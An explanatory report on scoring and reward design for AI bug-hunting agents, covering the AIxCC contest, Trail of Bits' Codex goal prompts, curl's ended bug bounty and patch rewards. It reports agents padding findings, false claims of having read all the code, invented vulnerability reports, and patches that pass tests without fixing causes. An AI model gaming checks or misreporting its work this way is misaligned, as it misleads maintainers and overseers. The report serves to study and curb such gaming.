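This is more lenient than a fixed deduction. For example, a team might have ten accurate submissions worth 40 points in total and be considering submitting a proof worth two more. If the team has made no mistakes, it loses only 0.003 points when the proof fails, so even a one-in-700 chance of success is worth taking. If it has already made ten mistakes, it loses about half a point, and submitting is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 18%. The organisers wanted to discourage spam without discouraging experiments. A system can run a proof before submitting it, so it rarely has to guess.

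Duplicate proofs of one flaw earned nothing extra but didn't lower accuracy, because varied proofs help to test patches. Redundant patches did lower accuracy, and the organisers credited only the smallest set of patches that fixed everything the team had fixed, so no team could gain by splitting one repair into several. A patch had to stop every known proof of the flaw, including proofs from rival teams. A patch that broke the program's normal functions earned nothing but didn't count as inaccurate, because developers routinely revise patches after a failed test.

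### How the teams responded

All seven teams submitted each distinct proof as soon as they had it, which is what a maintainer would want. They were more cautious with patches. In *Two-year Recap* (2025), lkmidas, a member of the team 42-b3yond-6ug, complains that the accuracy rule created a "gamesmanship element". The team built two extra components to handle it. The system tested each patch against the proofs for other bugs, and if two patches each stopped the proofs for the other's bug, it submitted only one.

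That work would also spare a real maintainer from reading two patches for one flaw. But the team finished it very close to the deadline, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the team's low patch score (14.2 points, against the winner's 171.0) partly to a bug in its patch submission system. Other teams delayed patches that a maintainer might have preferred to see sooner. Shellphish held patches for at least an hour to find a smaller set, and Lacrosse waited until half an hour before the deadline to submit patches that had no proof.

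Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that a team's proofs could also defeat rivals' patches and reduce their accuracy. As long as the proofs are valid, this rivalry tests the patches more thoroughly.

| Team | Accurate patches | Score before penalty | Accuracy penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 83.8% | 393.2 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 79.2% | 220.0 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
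| Theori | 31.7% | 227.0 | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 23.3% | 167.2 | 13.5 | 153.7 |

Theori would have placed second without the penalty. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low accuracy of Theori and Fuzzing Brain to bursts of invalid patches on one or two targets, probably because the systems generated many patches in parallel and didn't remove duplicates well enough. That looks like a design fault, not an attempt to game the score. The ranking is only a rough guide to the effects of the scoring rules, because several systems, including those of Trail of Bits and Theori, stopped working partway through the final.

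In addition to using the formula, the organisers banned patches that hide a flaw, such as one that stops a memory error by deleting every call that frees memory, and patches that help the program avoid the sanitizer. This ban works only if people inspect the patches. The organisers also said that exploiting the scoring without fixing vulnerabilities was against the spirit of the contest, and admitted that they couldn't rule out loopholes.

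### Writing a goal into the prompt

All operators can change the goals they give an agent, though few can retrain its model. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, an initiative to find and fix bugs in open-source software. Its *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet*, published in July 2026, describes what its engineers learned from giving long-running goals to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

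One of the worst goals was just to find bugs in a named project. The goal didn't define when the work was done, so Codex kept running and returned bugs that made no practical difference.

Adding a second aim caused a different problem. On zlib, a widely used compression library, Codex kept testing the parts of the code it had found first. The engineers added coverage requirements to the prompt, and Codex then put coverage ahead of finding vulnerabilities. Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict much the same of a worker with two tasks, one of them easier to measure.

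The engineers got much better results by taking coverage out of the prompt. They first asked Codex to read the whole codebase and choose the five most promising places to attack. They then started a separate session for each, plus one that could explore the rest freely. The engineers handled coverage through how they divided the work, and each agent had only one outcome to pursue.

They applied the same principle to the Rust compiler. For each past bug that Rust's maintainers had marked critical, one agent looked for another flaw with the same cause. If two different models both accepted a candidate, a person checked that it wasn't a duplicate before reporting it.

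Trail of Bits also recommends stating what doesn't count. One goal was to find exactly one new critical flaw in a client for Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, that would let a remote attacker run code. The agent had to reject anything that required control of the user's own configuration, passwords or administrator access. It also had to search for existing reports of the flaw, supply a minimal proof, and stop after one valid finding. Since extra findings add nothing, the agent has no reason to pad a list. It could still stretch the definition of "critical", so someone else has to check the result.

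Deciding how narrow to make the goal takes judgement. When the engineers gave Codex the exact cause of a known bug and asked for similar ones, it found nothing. When they described the kind of bug in one sentence, it found many, and they reported nine of them.

Codex wrote most of these goals from a description of the likely attackers. The engineers ask it to list the shortcuts a model could take to satisfy each goal and to rule them out before the session starts. When they notice a new shortcut, they rule it out in the next version of the goal. This precaution takes little effort, but a model may overlook the same loopholes when it writes the goal as when it pursues it, or may find new ones only during the work.

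Codex tended to skip parts of the code even when told to read everything, so Trail of Bits built aicov, a tool that records which lines the agent has read. The record doesn't depend on the agent's own account, so it can expose a false claim to have read the whole program. But the zlib sessions are a warning against making the amount of code read a goal in itself.

Trail of Bits also advises treating a report of no bugs as an intermediate result. Codex sometimes gave such reports, so Trail of Bits writes goals that tell the agent to keep going. This may be sensible when agents give up early, but it seems risky because it adds to the pressure to invent a bug. It would be safer to require a record of what the agent tried and then accept "no bug found" as an answer.

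This evidence comes from practitioners' experience, not a controlled trial. Trail of Bits doesn't report how many sessions it ran with each kind of goal or how many false findings each produced, and it was working in partnership with the company that makes Codex. One outside check comes from curl, where a Trail of Bits engineer spent a week in June 2026. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, this produced a list of 22 issues, and curl treated one as a confirmed vulnerability. The rest were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives. The list was useful to the project, but it suggests that even with careful goals, many reported bugs won't be vulnerabilities.

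### What happened when curl stopped paying

A bug bounty pays for a confirmed flaw, and a reporter whose finding is rejected loses only the effort of producing it. That effort used to be substantial. Someone who spends ten hours on a report, at $50 an hour, must be certain of a $500 reward to break even. If an AI scan produces a finding for nine cents, as in Contrast Security's example, the reporter breaks even with about a one in 5,600 chance of the same reward, but maintainers still have to read every report.

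curl started its bounty in April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg announced that it would stop on 31 January 2026, so no rewards were available from 1 February. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation, which was that rewards created "too strong incentives" to invent flaws.

| Period | Reward | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
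|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yes | Less than half the 2025 rate | About 15% |
| The bounty's seventh year | Yes | 3–4 a week in Stenberg's account | Below the 2024 share |
| One week in December 2025 | Yes | 12 through HackerOne | None |
| March and April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| One week in April 2026 | No | 7 | 1 |
| One week in August 2026 | No | 7 | 1 |

The single-week figures come from Stenberg's newsletters: *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* and *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. One week's figures prove little by themselves, because even if 15% of reports were valid, a week with 12 reports would contain no valid ones about 14% of the time. Some good reports also arrived by email in the December week. The longer periods are more informative. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April invented reports were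 no longer a problem, and a larger share of reports than before described at least a real bug.

Better AI models probably explain much of the improvement in curl's reports after the reward ended. Models improved over the same months, and by April almost every report to curl showed signs of AI use. When Stenberg asked maintainers elsewhere whether they were also seeing more and better reports, people from 27 other projects said they were, and those projects can't all have ended a bounty that February. curl also moved its reports to GitHub in February and back to HackerOne in March, and Stenberg dates the improvement from the move back.

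The number of reports doubled without payment, though it might have risen further with a reward. Some reporters may simply want credit. One asked MITRE to overrule curl's decision not to issue a CVE record for a bug that required an invalid website name and several other unlikely conditions. Stenberg had to explain the decision three times between February and June before MITRE agreed. Reporters can also count the CVE records credited to them, and ending a cash reward doesn't affect that count.

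Ending the bounty hadn't reduced the load, so curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg reports that no emergency arose, though it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. The feared backlog didn't arrive in August either. Since 26 October, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where others can help assess them. Stenberg isn't worried that people will publish a serious flaw by mistake, because reporters almost never understate severity.

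A refundable deposit would discourage bad reports more directly, because reporters would lose money when a report is rejected. It would also turn away newcomers who have found a real flaw but aren't sure of it, for the same reason that a large c keeps an agent from reporting.

### Paying for fixes

A merged patch is a better target than a report in one way, because an independent maintainer has judged it worth adding to the project. *Introducing Patch the Planet* describes the first week of a Trail of Bits initiative. The company's engineers submitted 64 sets of changes to 19 projects, and maintainers had already merged 37 of them. The engineers also filed 51 issues, 19 of which were closed with a fix.

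Some of the 37 merged changes added tests, automatic security scans or features that maintainers had been meaning to add, rather than repairing vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits suggests that its best contributions may not have been bug fixes. Maintainers of the Python library aiohttp wrote and merged eight security fixes themselves within hours of receiving private reports. If Trail of Bits were paid for each of its own merged patches, it would earn the full amount for a minor tidy-up but nothing for those eight fixes.

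Rewarding patches also helps less when writing them isn't the slow part. Stenberg notes that reports rarely include a fix, but that fixing a flaw is usually quick once curl's maintainers have confirmed it. Most of the work is deciding whether the flaw is real and whether it matters. The reward for an agent working on curl should therefore depend on a good reproducer and a clear explanation as well as a patch.

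The more serious problem is that a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code and a simpler AI repair agent working proofs for the contest's 63 vulnerabilities. They checked each patch automatically by building the program, rerunning the proof and running the functionality tests. Two people then reviewed the patches that passed and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of the simpler agent's 57 (46%).

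Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause. One, for example, cut off an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. Others blocked one way to trigger a flaw but missed another. One patch made an image library produce wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and another introduced a memory leak. These patches may have been the best the agents could do, since a crash report often shows where a program fails rather than where the original mistake is. But all of them would get full marks on the automatic checks, so training an agent on those checks would reinforce writing patches like these.

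Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the tests would still miss the ones they make. Careful review also takes a lot of labor. The manual checks took two person-weeks, while the models' work cost about $341.

An operator can improve the tests by having other agents attack each patch, as the contest did with rival teams' proofs. Curl now gets similar scrutiny without anyone organising it. Stenberg describes an "army" of researchers who run AI tools on each newly announced fix, looking for omissions and similar mistakes. A payer could hold back part of the reward until a patch has survived a few months of such scrutiny.

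Stenberg proposes tracking the age of newly discovered vulnerabilities over longer periods. If tools had found nearly all the old flaws, new reports would mostly concern recently written code. At curl, the average age hadn't begun to fall when Stenberg looked, so many old flaws probably remain. Filing more reports of old flaws can't improve this figure, but a team could make it look better by searching only new code.

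### Matching the target to the setting

| Target | What it rewards | How someone could game it | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed findings, with no deduction | Any real flaw | Report every suspicion and choose easy flaws | Rough tracking, with nothing at stake |
| Findings weighted by severity, minus a cost for rejections | Reports worth their review time | Fool the validator or the severity rater | Training and comparing agents |
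| One defined outcome in the prompt | A thorough search for one kind of flaw | Stretch the definition | Individual sessions |
| Payment for accepted reports | Effort by outsiders | Send many cheap guesses and overstate severity | Projects that can screen reports cheaply |
| Patches that pass tests | Quick repairs | Stop the crash and leave the cause | An early filter |
| Merged patches | Work that maintainers want | Split repairs or send trivial ones | Teams working closely with maintainers |
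| Patches that withstand later attacks | Lasting repairs | Choose flaws that nobody will look at again | Paying or judging a programme over months |

Training involves scoring thousands of attempts, so it can't wait for maintainers to judge each one. Severity-weighted points with a deduction for false reports seem the best choice for training, provided that the checks run where the agent can't change them and people audit a sample. The operator should base the deduction on the effort needed to review a report, but keep it low enough that the agent still mentions serious flaws it is unsure about.

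An operator who only writes prompts doesn't need points. The prompt can name a single outcome, list exclusions and say that finding nothing is acceptable, which gives the agent less to inflate. The monitor can still record the number of findings per session, but the agent doesn't need to be told.

For outside reporters and whole programmes, speed matters less than whether the software ends up safer. It makes sense to pay for a confirmed flaw that comes with a reproducer and a usable patch, and to pay more if the patch lasts. Where maintainers write their own fixes, as at aiohttp, the finder should get the same credit as for a merged patch. Otherwise agents will have an incentive to compete with maintainers over who writes the fix.
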